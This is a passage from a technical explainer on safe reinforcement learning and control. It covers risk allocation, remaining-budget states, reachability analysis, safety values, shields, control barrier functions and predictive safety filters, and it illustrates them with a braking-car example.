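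Iterative risk allocation moves the unused risk to where the plan needs it. *Stochastic Data-Driven Predictive Control with Equivalence to Stochastic MPC* (2023) and *Chance-Constrained Gaussian Mixture Steering to a Terminal Gaussian Distribution* (2024) both describe versions of the procedure:

1. Compute the best plan for the current shares.
2. Find the steps at which the plan uses its whole share.
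3. Reduce every other share part of the way towards the risk that the plan actually takes there.
4. Divide the freed risk among the steps that used their whole share, and compute the plan again.

The planner stops when the plan no longer improves noticeably.

Suppose a car has a risk budget of 1 percent for driving through a narrow gate and across an open yard. Equal shares give each part 0.5 percent. Crossing the yard takes only 0.01 percent, while the gate uses its whole share and the car still has to drive through it slowly. If each round of reallocation halves the gap between the yard's share and the risk of crossing it, the yard's share falls to 0.255 percent and then to 0.1325 percent. The gate's share rises to 0.745 percent and then to 0.8675 percent, so the car can drive through faster within the same total budget. A round can't make the best plan worse, because the previous plan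 still fits within the new shares.

*Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) compared equal shares with iterative allocation in a simulation with a total risk budget of 3 percent. The true probability of failure was far below 3 percent with equal shares and very close to it with iterative allocation. Risk allocation is still used, for example in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026). But the planner needs a model that predicts the risk at each step, and adding up those risks greatly overstates the total when violations occur together in the same trajectories. For the clustered policy, the risks add up to 100 percent, although the true probability that a trajectory contains a violation is 1 percent.

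### Carrying the remaining budget in the state

If the designer limits a trajectory's total cost, the agent can subtract each cost as it arises and keep track of what is left. Wachi and colleagues write the remaining budget as

$$\eta_0=\xi,\qquad \eta_{h+1}=\frac{\eta_h-c(s_h,a_h)}{\gamma_c}$$

Dividing the remaining budget by the discount factor accounts for the lower weight of later costs. With $\gamma_c=0.9$, an agent that starts with a budget of 1 and incurs a cost of 0.5 has $(1-0.5)/0.9 \approx 0.56$ left for later steps. The total stays within the limit exactly when no single cost exceeds the budget remaining at that step. This turns a limit on the whole trajectory into a limit on each step that depends on the costs the agent has already incurred.

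*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) adds the remaining budget to the state and changes the objective to enforce the limit. The policy can then take more risk when more of the budget is left. The enlarged problem satisfies the Bellman equation, so designers can apply any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to it, and a policy can generalise across budgets. The paper presents the method as a step towards satisfying limits with probability one.

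That strictness can reduce the reward an agent earns. In an example by Jiang and colleagues, some routes earn a reward of 8 at a cost of 5, another earns 3 at a cost of 3, and the cost limit is 4. If every trajectory must respect the limit, the agent always takes the route with a cost of 3 and earns 3. If only the average must, it can take a route with a cost of 5 half the time, for an average cost of 4 and an average reward of 5.5. Jiang and colleagues consider the strict solution too conservative, which is reasonable if the cost is money. But if the cost is battery charge and the battery holds 4 units, limiting only the average leaves the vehicle stranded on half of its journeys.

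Their own method also adds the accumulated cost to the state, but it penalises only trajectories that exceed the limit. A penalty slightly above 1 per unit of cost is then enough to make the lower-cost route preferable. A conventional Lagrangian method penalises every trajectory for its cost, including the safe ones, and needs a penalty above 2.5.

An agent that knows its remaining budget can still end up exceeding it. Suppose the braking car may exceed a speed of 2 on only one step, and it is travelling at speed 3 with its budget intact. Accelerating incurs one unit of cost, which is within the budget, but the car then needs another step at speed 3 before it can slow to 2. A check on only the immediate cost would allow the acceleration, after which the car cannot avoid exceeding its budget.

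Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, solve this with budget-conditioned reachability. For each action they estimate $Q_C^*(s,a)$, the lowest expected future cost that the agent can achieve after taking it, including the cost of the action itself. With a remaining budget of $\delta$, the agent may choose only actions for which

$$Q_C^*(s,a)\le\delta$$

For the car at speed 3, braking has a value of 0, maintaining speed has a value of 1, and accelerating has a value of 2. A budget of 1 therefore rules out accelerating. This check resembles the one based on the recoverable set, but the set of permitted states grows with the budget.

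When results are random, subtracting the exact costs no longer works. Suppose an action costs nothing now but leads with equal probability to a state where the agent can avoid all further cost or to one where it must pay at least 2. The expected cost is 1, so an agent with a budget of 1 may take the action. If it is unlucky, it still has a budget of 1 but needs 2, and no permitted action remains. Brahmanage and Kumar replace the subtraction with a different update:

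$$\delta'=V_C^*(s')+\frac{\delta-Q_C^*(s,a)}{\gamma}$$

where $V_C^*(s')$ is the lowest expected cost from the new state. In the example, the unlucky agent now receives a budget of 2 and the lucky one a budget of 0. They prove that the agent always has a permitted action and that its expected total cost stays within the original limit, provided some policy can meet that limit. The unlucky trajectory still costs 2, so the guarantee covers the average and not each trajectory. The rule may also exclude some policies that would have met the limit.

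The proof assumes exact values, but in practice the agent has to learn them from recorded data. Brahmanage and Kumar tested their method on 38 benchmark tasks in three groups, and its average cost in each group was between 57 and 81 percent of the limit. On one task, PointButton1, some runs must have gone well over the limit, because the mean cost was 79 percent of the limit with a standard deviation of 210 percent. In a test on recorded ship traffic in the Singapore Strait, the method had the highest success rate, 88 percent against 73 for the next best. Its rate of close encounters with other ships was 0.26, higher than the 0.11 to 0.23 of the other learning methods but below the 0.3 of the recorded ships.

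### Haviv's objection

Under this update, the budget in a state depends partly on the risks of branches that the agent did not take. Haviv objected to this feature of expected-cost limits in *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996), and showed that such limits can violate Bellman's principle of optimality. According to this principle, the rest of an optimal policy is optimal from whichever state the agent reaches.

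Chong, Miller and Adaska restate an earlier example in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011). The constraint limits the share of time the agent spends in certain undesirable states. The agent first enters one of two branches at random, with equal probability. On one branch it has no choice and spends 20 percent of its time in those states. On the other it chooses between actions $a$ and $b$, and if it chooses $b$ it spends 10 percent of its time in them. Choosing $b$ therefore gives an average of 15 percent over both branches.

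Suppose the limit is 12.5 percent, $b$ earns more than $a$, and $a$ avoids the undesirable states altogether. When the limit is applied from the start, $b$ breaks it, so the optimal policy chooses $a$. An agent that reaches the choice and applies the same limit again from there would prefer $b$, because 10 percent is within the limit. Haviv notes that limits on each individual trajectory do not have this drawback. In this example, however, no policy could meet such a limit, because the branch without a choice always exceeds it.

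Chong, Miller and Adaska reply that the original policy remains optimal at later states for a problem with a modified limit. The branch without a choice contributes half of 20 percent, or 10 points, to the average. That leaves 2.5 points for the other branch, so the agent may spend at most 5 percent of its time there in undesirable states. Action $b$ breaks this modified limit too, so an agent that keeps track of this limit has no reason to change its plan.

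The reply makes the policy consistent but does not guarantee safety in every state. If the branch without a choice contained no undesirable states, the modified limit on the other branch would be 25 percent, twice the designer's limit. An agent there could exceed the designer's limit because it would have been safe on the branch without a choice.

### Rules that no single state breaks

Some rules concern a combination of events. For example, drinking wine and driving are each harmless, but driving after drinking wine is not. Dong, Zhu and colleagues call such rules trajectory-level constraints in *From Text to Trajectory* (2024). Their other examples include touching lava no more than three times and leaving a gassed area within five minutes, before the gas mask fails.

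If the designers know the rule, they can add the missing facts to the state, just as Sauté RL adds the remaining budget. One extra variable records whether the driver has drunk wine, and a counter records contacts with lava, so the state again contains everything about the past that matters. Doing this by hand for every rule takes a lot of work, so Dong and colleagues trained a system to apply rules written in ordinary English. They used more than 200 rules, which limited how often something happened, the order of events, how close the agent came to a hazard, or how many health points it lost in total.

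One neural network encodes the trajectory so far and another encodes the rule. Training brings the two encodings together when the trajectory breaks the rule. In a test, the system detected 98 percent of violations, though about one in five of its alarms was false. Agents trained with its predictions broke the rules up to four times less often than agents trained with exact, handwritten checking functions. The exact functions gave a cost only at the moment of violation, whereas the learned system also assigned costs to earlier actions that led towards it. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the agents still committed some violations.

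Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, address cases where people can recognise an unsafe trajectory but cannot write down the rule. They train a recurrent neural network, which updates a summary $h_t$ of the history at each step, on trajectories labelled safe or unsafe. The network estimates the probability that a whole trajectory is safe as a product:

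$$P(\text{safe})=\prod_{t=0}^{T}P(\psi_t=1\mid s_t,h_t,a_t)$$

Here $\psi_t=1$ means that step $t$ is safe given the history. If any one step has a 0.01 probability of being safe, the whole product is at most 0.01. The designer then sets the minimum proportion of trajectories that must be safe, which is another form of chance constraint.

The policy also needs the summary of the history, since the same action in the same state may be safe or unsafe depending on what happened before. When Low and Kumar gave the policy only the current state, it could not fully comply with the constraint. They collected the training trajectories while an agent without safety constraints was learning, so the system learned to recognise violations from ones that had already happened.

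## Reachability: finding the states from which safety can be kept

A designer who knows a system's dynamics can compute its irrecoverable states by working backwards from the forbidden states, without observing any violations. Engineers call this backward reachability analysis.

### Working backwards from the violations

The basic procedure, backward induction, starts with the set of forbidden states and adds every state where all available actions lead into the set, because an agent there cannot avoid entering it. Other states may then have only actions that lead into the larger set, so the procedure repeats until a round adds no states. The remaining states form the recoverable set.

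Suppose the braking car has a top speed of 4. The table shows which distances from the wall each round adds at each speed.

| Speed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | | |
| 3 | 0, 1 | 2 | |
| 4 | 0, 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5 |

The first round adds (0, 2) because even braking takes the car into the wall. The second adds (2, 3), where braking leads to (0, 2) and the other actions cause a crash at once. The third adds (5, 4), where braking leads to (2, 3) and keeping speed leads to (1, 4). A fourth round adds nothing. The ten states in the table are exactly those with $d < v(v-1)/2$, which is the boundary found by algebra. The procedure also works for systems that have no such formula.

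Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, give a version for tasks that last $H$ steps and may have random results. Let $U$ be the set of unsafe states and $N_t(s,a)$ the set of states that may follow action $a$ at step $t$, however small their probability. Starting from $U_H = U$, they define

$$U_t = U_{t+1}\cup\{\,s : N_t(s,a)\cap U_{t+1}\neq\emptyset\ \text{for every } a\,\}$$

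They call the states in $U_t$ potentially unsafe. The safe actions in a state are those that cannot lead to a potentially unsafe state on the next step:

$$A_t^{\text{safe}}(s) = \{\,a : N_t(s,a)\cap U_{t+1}=\emptyset\,\}$$

At (9, 3), with enough steps left, these are again braking and keeping speed. A policy that never reaches an unsafe state exists exactly when the starting state lies outside $U_1$. The number of remaining steps matters. With only two steps left, (5, 4) does not count as potentially unsafe, because the episode would end just before the crash.

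The calculation requires knowing which states can follow each action. Xiong and colleagues also propose an algorithm for an agent that has to discover this. It starts by treating every action as safe, so it causes violations early on, and it records each new next state when it occurs. They prove that the total violation grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the average per step falls towards zero.

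### The safety value

Backward induction sorts states into two groups but does not measure how far a state is from the boundary between them. The safety value adds this information. Let $h(s)$ be a constraint value that is positive in a violation and zero or below in every permitted state. The safety value $V(s)$ is the highest constraint value still to come, counting the present one, when the agent acts to keep that worst value as low as possible. In a deterministic system, it satisfies

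$$V(s)=\max\left\{h(s),\ \min_a V(s')\right\}$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. A state is recoverable exactly when its safety value is zero or below.

For the car, let $h=-d$, and let the calculation continue past the wall so that a negative $d$ records how far beyond it the car would travel. The safety value is then the stopping distance minus the available distance:

$$V(d,v)=\frac{v(v-1)}{2}-d$$

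At (5, 4) this gives $6-5=1$, so even with full braking the car would stop one cell beyond the wall. The equation gives the same value if speed has no limit. Braking leads to (2, 3), whose value is 1, while keeping speed leads to a value of 5 and accelerating to a value of 10. The minimum is 1, and $\max\{-5, 1\}$ is also 1.

To compute the values without a formula, the designer starts with $V=h$ and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation. The value at (5, 4) goes from −5 to −2, 0 and 1, then stays at 1. It becomes positive in the third round, the same round in which backward induction adds the state. The starting point matters because the equation can have other solutions. For example, if $h$ never exceeds 10, a value of 10 in every state also satisfies it.

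This value differs from an ordinary return because it takes the maximum of the constraint values instead of their sum. When the car brakes from (5, 4), the constraint values up to the crash are −5, −2, 0 and 1. Their sum is −6, because the clear road at the start outweighs the crash at the end, but their maximum is 1 however much clear road comes before the crash. Hans and colleagues used the same principle for their gas turbine, but they tracked the lowest reward, so the signs are reversed.

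Sign conventions vary in this literature. In Wang, Cohen and colleagues' *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), a state is safe when its value is zero or above. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, use a constraint value that is never negative, so every safe state has a value of zero. This convention discards the safety margin, so a car that can only just stop would have the same value as one parked a hundred cells away.

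The equation also implies that whenever $V(s)\le 0$, at least one action leads to another state with $V\le 0$, so checking one step ahead against the recoverable set is enough to keep the agent safe for ever. A safety filter, which replaces any proposed action that would endanger later safety, needs only this check. It carries out the proposed action if the next state's value is zero or below, and otherwise takes the action whose next state has the lowest value.

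Because the recoverable set is the largest safe set, this filter never blocks an action from which the agent could still recover. The guarantee assumes that the agent starts inside the set and that the model and the values are exact. Wang and colleagues add that checking safety at separate time steps does not by itself ensure safety between them.

### Continuous time and worst-case disturbances

Control theorists studied this problem long before it reached reinforcement learning. In *Infinite Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control* (1972), Dimitri Bertsekas asked when a controller can keep an uncertain system inside a given region forever. Jean-Pierre Aubin developed a general theory of such problems in *Viability Theory* (1991), where he called the recoverable set the viability kernel. Control engineers call a set control-invariant if, from every state in it,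 some choice of controls keeps the system inside.

Wang and colleagues use Nagumo's theorem for continuous time, where there is no next state to check. The theorem requires that at every point on the set's boundary, some action moves the system along the boundary or back inside. For a car that can brake at rate $b$, the boundary is $d=v^2/2b$, where the distance to the wall equals the stopping distance. Under full braking, both distances shrink at speed $v$, so the car moves along the boundary until it stops at the wall.

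Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the safety value for continuous systems and can include disturbances such as wind. Its theory comes from differential games, as Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026) explain in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. The controller is one player and the disturbance is the other. The disturbance may respond to the controller's present and past actions but cannot use its future ones. With time steps, the equation becomes

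$$V(s)=\max\left\{h(s),\ \min_a\max_w V(s')\right\}$$

where $w$ is the disturbance. Suppose a gust can push the car one extra cell on every step in which it moves. Braking from speed 4 may then take $4+3+2=9$ cells instead of 6, so the car at (6, 4) is no longer recoverable.

In continuous time, Ganai and colleagues give the equation as

$$0=\max\left\{h(s)-V(s,t),\ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t}+\min_a\max_w \nabla_s V^{\top} f(s,a,w)\right\}$$

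Here $f$ is the rate at which the state changes. If the worst moment is now, the safety value equals the constraint value, so the first term is zero. If the worst moment comes later, the value stays constant while both players act as well as they can, so the second term is zero. A solver starts at a final time, where $V=h$, and works backwards until the values stop changing.

Wang and colleagues applied this method, without a disturbance, to a small simulated car on a race track. The car's state is its two position coordinates, heading, speed and rate of turn. At higher speeds, the safe set excludes more of the track near its edges, because the car needs more room to stop or turn. The solver had to work five seconds backward in time before the values converged.

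### Random dynamics

A worst-case calculation assumes a rare gust could strike at every step, which can make the agent far too cautious. The rule of Xiong and colleagues has the same effect when actions have random results. For the car whose brakes fail 1 percent of the time, it classifies every moving state as potentially unsafe if enough steps are left.

The alternative is to compute how likely a violation is. Let $\phi(s)$ be the lowest probability of a violation that any policy can achieve from state $s$. It equals 1 in a violation, and in every other state it satisfies

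$$\phi(s)=\min_a\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\phi(s')$$

A car at (0, 1) has one chance to brake, so its risk is 1 percent. At (1, 2), it crashes if the brakes fail and otherwise reaches (0, 1), so its risk is $0.01+0.99\times0.01$, or 1.99 percent. The same calculation gives 2.97 percent at (3, 3) and 3.9 percent at (6, 4). Which states are in the safe set now depends on the risk limit the designer chooses. With a limit of 3 percent, the set includes (3, 3) but not (6, 4).

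Averaging the earlier safety value can make a dangerous action look safe. Suppose an action leaves a car equally likely to stop three cells short of the wall or one cell beyond it. The average of −3 and 1 is −1, which counts as safe although the car crashes half the time. Ganai and colleagues therefore replace $h$ with an indicator that is 1 in states that violate the constraint and 0 elsewhere, so that the average is the probability of a violation.

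A one-step check against a probabilistic safe set gives weaker protection than a check against a strict one. Suppose the check allows any action after which the lowest achievable risk is at most 1 percent. An agent can take a 1 percent risk, survive, return to complete safety, and then take the same risk again. These risks accumulate, so the agent also needs a risk budget for the whole trajectory, like those in the previous section.

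*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines one set of states from which some policy stays safe and another from which the agent's own policy does. Suppose a car with perfect brakes follows a policy of braking only within three cells of the wall. At (6, 4), this policy keeps the speed at 4 and takes the car to (2, 4), and the car then crashes even though (6, 4) is recoverable. A crash under one policy therefore does not prove that the starting state was irrecoverable.

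Confusing the two can stop an agent from learning a stable policy. *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2021) demonstrates this with two states in a row between a failure state and a goal. In the first state, the agent chooses to move left towards failure or right towards the goal, and succeeds with probability 0.7. From the second state, it reaches the goal with probability 0.3 and otherwise returns to the first. Every step carries a penalty of 1, so the agent has an incentive to move left and end the episode sooner.

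The agent's failure probability must not exceed 0.85. If its current policy is to move right, moving left once and then following that policy gives a failure probability of about 0.82, which is within the limit, so the agent changes its policy to moving left. But moving left on every visit gives a probability of about 0.89, so the agent changes back, and the cycle repeats. Lee and colleagues stop the cycle by requiring each action to pass the earlier checks as well as the current one, so the agent does not return to an action it has already found unsafe.

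### Arriving at a goal

An agent can stay safe by doing nothing, as a parked car does. In a reach-avoid problem, it must also arrive at a target without a violation on the way. Let $\ell(s)$ be zero or below inside the target and positive outside. In the deterministic case, and without the discounting used in learning, the equation that Ganai and colleagues describe becomes

$$V(s)=\max\left\{h(s),\ \min\left\{\ell(s),\ \min_a V(s')\right\}\right\}$$

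The inner minimum allows the agent to have arrived already or to arrive later. The outer maximum makes the attempt fail if a violation comes first.

Suppose the car has to park exactly ten cells from the wall. It cannot reverse, so at speed 3 it must be at least 13 cells from the wall to park there. At (12, 3) it is safe, but full braking takes it to (9, 0), one cell past its parking place. The car can succeed from exactly the states with $d\ge 10+v(v-1)/2$, a smaller set than the recoverable states.

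A badly chosen target can undo the safety requirement. Hirsch and colleagues define the task so that the agent must respect the constraint only until it reaches the target. If the target is to pass a sign five cells from the wall at any speed, accelerating from (9, 3) counts as a success because the car arrives at (5, 4), even though it crashes three steps later. To prevent this, designers can restrict the target to recoverable states, for example by requiring the car to stop there.

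With random dynamics, the designer sets a minimum probability of success. Pan and colleagues describe a warehouse vehicle that must reach a loading dock without hitting a worker, while using as little battery charge as possible. Their basic method computes a lower bound on the probability of success, but discounting weakens the bound on long journeys. With a discount factor of 0.99, a vehicle that is certain to arrive after 200 steps has a bound of only 13 percent. To offset this, Pan and colleagues add a correction for journey length.

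### Shields

If a model is available before training, designers can calculate the safe actions in advance and restrict the agent to them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2018) proposed doing this with a shield, which is computed from a formal safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. The model only needs to describe what matters for safety. The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions, or it can check the agent's choice and replace an unsafe one. If the model is correct, even random exploration is safe, because the shield blocks any action that could make a violation unavoidable.

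Jansen and colleagues extended the method to random environments in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (2020). For each action they calculate the probability of a violation within a limited number of steps, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield blocks actions that are much riskier than the safest one available. The safest action is therefore always allowed, whereas a fixed limit on risk could block every action in a dangerous state.

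### Control barrier functions

A filter that acts only at the edge of the safe set can make a machine move erratically, because the task policy may keep driving it back to the edge. Control barrier functions limit how fast the agent may approach. Such a function $B$ is zero or above inside a set of permitted states and negative outside it. In discrete time, every state in the set must offer an action for which

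$$B(s')\ge\beta(B(s))$$

where $\beta$ is an increasing function with $\beta(0)=0$. With $\beta(r)=r/2$, the agent may use up at most half of its remaining margin in one step.

For the braking car, let the margin be $B=d-v(v-1)/2$. At (13, 3) the margin is 10. Accelerating would take the car to (9, 4), which is recoverable but has a margin of only 3, so the filter rejects it. Keeping speed leaves a margin of 7, which the filter permits. The filter chooses the permitted action closest to the policy's proposal, which here is keeping speed. For many continuous systems, this choice is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem that a computer can solve fast enough to control a moving machine.

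Suitable functions are hard to find. Wang and colleagues note that no general formula exists and that valid functions often certify a smaller set than the largest possible one. For a car with a top speed of 4, a designer could require $d$ to be at least $3(v-1)$ and at least 0. Braking always keeps the car within this rule, so the rule is safe, but it requires nine cells at speed 4 when six would be enough.

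Some constructions make the opposite error and include unsafe states. One standard method assumes that the controls have no limits. On the simulated race track, Wang and colleagues found that its set included many states from which the car, with its limited acceleration and steering, could not stay safe. A designer therefore has to check a barrier function against the forces the machine can produce.

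### The cost of exact computation

A continuous system has infinitely many states, so solvers compute the safety value at the points of a grid. With $M$ points along each of $n$ dimensions, the grid has $M^n$ points. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) shows that the work grows in proportion to the time horizon, so looking twice as far ahead takes about twice as long. However, each extra state variable multiplies the work by $M$. At 100 points per dimension, the braking car's two variables need 10,000 points, and a system with six variables needs a trillion.

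In their 2024 survey, Ganai and colleagues reported that engineers had applied grid methods in practice to systems with at most six dimensions. Wang and colleagues still give six as the limit on standard hardware, unless the system has structure that simplifies the problem. Even their five-dimensional race car needed a grid of about 159 million points.

Computing the safety value on a grid can be impractical even in six dimensions. *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) describes trying this for a six-dimensional model of a small racing car. Even with a coarser grid, the computation took more than 115 hours and the result filled 2.4 gigabytes. If each value took four bytes, the grid had only about 29 points per dimension. The controller using it crashed before completing a three-lap trial because estimates between the widely spaced grid points were too imprecise.

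Faster hardware helps most with small systems. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, wrote a solver for graphics processors that recomputes a three-dimensional pursuit problem 112 times a second and a four-dimensional problem, with 31 points per dimension, 61 times a second. With 51 points per dimension, a single solution takes 0.22 seconds, too slow for their target of 30 a second. They state that the exponential growth with dimension remains.

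A safe set is valid only for the obstacles and dynamics in the model, so it has to be recomputed when they change. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that a robot discovering its surroundings through its sensors would strictly need a new solution after every observation. For larger systems, researchers train neural networks to approximate the safety value. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on problems with up to 80 dimensions.

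## Looking ahead over a limited horizon, with a condition on the final state

When a system has too many state variables for a grid, the agent can instead plan forwards from its current state. Before taking an action, it uses a model to search for a sequence of actions that begins with the proposed one and avoids violations for a fixed number of steps, called the look-ahead horizon. The search covers only states that the agent could soon reach, so it may be feasible even when computing the whole recoverable set is not. But the plan ends at the horizon, and a violation may become unavoidable just beyond it.

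### What the plan has to achieve

Suppose the braking car is at (9, 3) and its driver wants to accelerate. A two-step look-ahead finds a plan that accelerates to (5, 4) and then brakes to (2, 3). Neither state is a violation, so the check allows the action, even though the car can't avoid the wall once it accelerates. A three-step look-ahead also allows it, because braking again leads to (0, 2), which isn't a violation either. A four-step look-ahead rejects it, because every plan that starts by accelerating hits the wall within four steps.

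Designers can also require a plan to end in a terminal safe set, which is a set of permitted states from which a known backup policy keeps the system safe forever. For the car, the simplest such set contains every permitted state with a speed of 0, and the backup policy is to stay stopped. The table shows which actions each kind of check allows at (9, 3).

| Steps in the plan | No final condition | Must end with the car stopped | Must end in the recoverable set |
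|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all three | none | brake, keep speed |
| 2 | all three | none | brake, keep speed |
| 3 | all three | brake | brake, keep speed |
| 4 | brake, keep speed | brake, keep speed | brake, keep speed |

With a two-step horizon, requiring the car to stop rules out every action, including the two harmless ones, because a car at speed 3 needs three steps to stop. A plan that ends in a terminal safe set proves that the agent can stay safe, but the lack of such a plan may only mean that the horizon is too short. A check without a final condition can instead allow a fatal action.

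Four steps happen to be enough at (9, 3) even without a final condition, but not at higher speeds. At (14, 4), accelerating leads to (9, 5), where the car needs ten cells to stop and has only nine. The crash comes on the fifth step, so a four-step look-ahead misses it. In general, the look-ahead needs as many steps as the car's top speed.

With the recoverable set as the final condition, looking one step ahead gives the exact answer, but the designer must already know that set. One compromise is to let the plan end at any speed up to 1, from which the car can stop without moving another cell. Three steps are then enough at (9, 3) instead of four.

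### Why the safety lasts

A final condition makes a limited look-ahead protect the agent indefinitely. Suppose the agent has a plan of $N$ actions that avoids violations and ends in a terminal safe set, and that the backup policy never leaves this set. The argument then has four steps:

1. The agent takes the first action. If the model is exact, it arrives in the state that the plan predicted.
2. The other $N-1$ actions still lead from there to the terminal safe set without a violation.
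3. Once in the set, one action of the backup policy keeps the system inside it.
4. The remaining actions plus this backup action are therefore a valid plan of $N$ actions from the new state.

The same argument applies after every later action, so the agent never runs out of valid plans. Control engineers call this property recursive feasibility.

For example, the car at (9, 3) can keep its speed and then brake three times, passing through (6, 3), (4, 2) and (3, 1) before stopping at (3, 0). After the first action, the agent still has the three braking steps and can add a fourth step of standing still. At (6, 3) it can instead search for a new plan that starts with the action its policy now proposes, and it needs the old plan only if the search finds nothing.

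Without a final condition, the third step of the argument fails. The plan that accelerates from (9, 3) and brakes twice ends at (0, 2), and no action can extend it. A badly chosen final condition has the same defect, because if plans could end at any speed up to 2, (0, 2) would be an acceptable final state.

### Predicting regions instead of single states

The argument also assumed an exact model. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) extended the argument to systems whose dynamics the agent must partly learn. It used model predictive control, in which a controller plans over a limited horizon, carries out only the first action and then plans again.

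Their agent starts with a rough model and learns its error $g$ from data. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives both an estimate $\mu$ of the error and an uncertainty $\sigma$, which is small near past observations and large elsewhere. If $g$ is smooth enough, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the following holds for all states and actions at once:

$$|g(s,a)-\mu(s,a)|\le \beta\,\sigma(s,a)$$

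The designer has to assume a limit on how irregular $g$ can be, and the factor $\beta$ depends on that limit.

The agent uses this bound to predict an ellipsoid that contains the next state. Each later ellipsoid must contain every state reachable from any point in the previous one, so it combines the earlier uncertainty, the new uncertainty from the Gaussian process, and an allowance for the error from treating the dynamics as linear. This allowance increases with the size of the previous ellipsoid, so the ellipsoids can grow quickly.

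To slow this growth, the plan includes corrections. Each planned action has the form

$$\pi_t(s)=u_t+K_t(s-p_t)$$

where $u_t$ is the basic action, $p_t$ is the centre of the ellipsoid, and $K_t$ sets how strongly the agent corrects a deviation from the centre. Every ellipsoid must lie within the permitted states, and the last one must lie within the terminal safe set. If the agent finds no new plan, it continues with the old one and adds the backup controller at the end. Koller and colleagues prove by induction that an agent starting in the terminal safe set then stays safe for ever with probability at least $1-\delta$.

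The experiments used a simulated pendulum that falls over if it tilts too far for its weak motor to bring it back. The agent began with 25 observations from the safe set and then looked for the most informative ones it could safely collect. With a horizon of one step, it could go only one step outside the safe set and soon learned little more. It learned most with four steps. With five, the uncertainty about the final state was so large that the agent explored too cautiously, especially at first. The experiments also fixed $\beta$ at 2 because the theoretical value can be too conservative, so the proof does not strictly cover them.

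A horizon that suits safety may be too short for the task. A car may need only a few steps to return to the middle of its lane but many more to prepare for a bend. Koller and colleagues therefore let the agent compute a safety plan and a separate performance plan with the same first action. In the pendulum test, this version gathered more information at every safety horizon above one step.

### The predictive safety filter

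Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, separated the look-ahead from the policy altogether. Their predictive safety filter accepts a proposed action from any learning algorithm, or from a human driver, and searches for a safe plan whose first action is as close to the proposal as possible:

$$\min_{a_0,\ldots,a_{N-1}}\ \|a_{\text{proposed}}-a_0\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_0,\ldots,s_{N-1}\in \mathbb{X},\quad s_N\in S_T$$

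Here $\mathbb{X}$ is the set of permitted states and $S_T$ is the terminal safe set. If some safe plan starts with the proposed action, the filter leaves the action unchanged. If the driver wants to accelerate at (9, 3), a four-step filter that requires the car to stop makes it keep its speed instead, because that is the safe action closest to the one proposed.

From any state in their terminal safe set, the backup policy must keep the system within the permitted states, but the system may leave the terminal set. The agent therefore cannot always form a new $N$-step plan by adding one action to the rest of the old one. If the filter finds no plan of $N$ steps, it looks for one of $N-1$ steps, which must exist because the rest of the old plan is such a plan. It can keep shortening the horizon until the system reaches the terminal set and the backup policy takes over.

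The filter plans with the model's best estimate and handles errors by tightening the limits for later steps. At step $i$ of the plan, each limit shrinks by the fraction

$$\epsilon_i=\epsilon\,\frac{1-\sqrt{\rho}^{\,i}}{1-\sqrt{\rho}}$$

The number $\epsilon$ sets the margin for one step of error. The number $\rho$, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly a controller can return the system to its planned path, and a smaller value means a faster return.

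In their test, a pendulum had to swing from hanging down to upright at 180 degrees without passing 185 degrees. With $\epsilon=0.02$, $\rho=0.99$ and a horizon of 20 steps, the formula gives a reduction of 38 percent at the last step. Every plan has to end in the terminal safe set, where the pendulum moves slowly and is within 30 degrees of hanging straight down. The reduction narrows that range to about 19 degrees. The pendulum may swing much higher on the way, as long as the plan brings it back down by the last step. With a horizon of 58 steps or more, the reduction would exceed 100 percent and no plan would be accepted.

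The pendulum reached the upright position after eight episodes, about 30 seconds of experience, without breaking a limit. The filter intervened less often as the model improved. Without the filter, the same learning policy broke the limits. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that for any chosen $\epsilon$, the filter works with the desired probability if the model error is small enough and a safe plan exists at the start. They used simulation to choose the values for the test.

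The real system may still differ from the model by more than the margin allows. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations can make the filter fail. They add a second planning problem in which the plan may break the limits for a penalty. This problem always has a solution, and solving it repeatedly guides the system back towards states where the original filter works.

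Gaussian processes become slow with large amounts of data, so recent work uses neural networks instead. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) trains several networks on the same data and compares their predictions. If the networks disagree, the agent has too little data about that state and action. The comparison matters because planners tend to choose plans that the model wrongly predicts will go well, a problem called model exploitation.

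Their filter, UPSi, allows a plan to use only states and actions for which

$$\frac{\text{variance from random noise}}{\text{variance from random noise}+\text{variance between the networks}}\ \ge\ \xi$$

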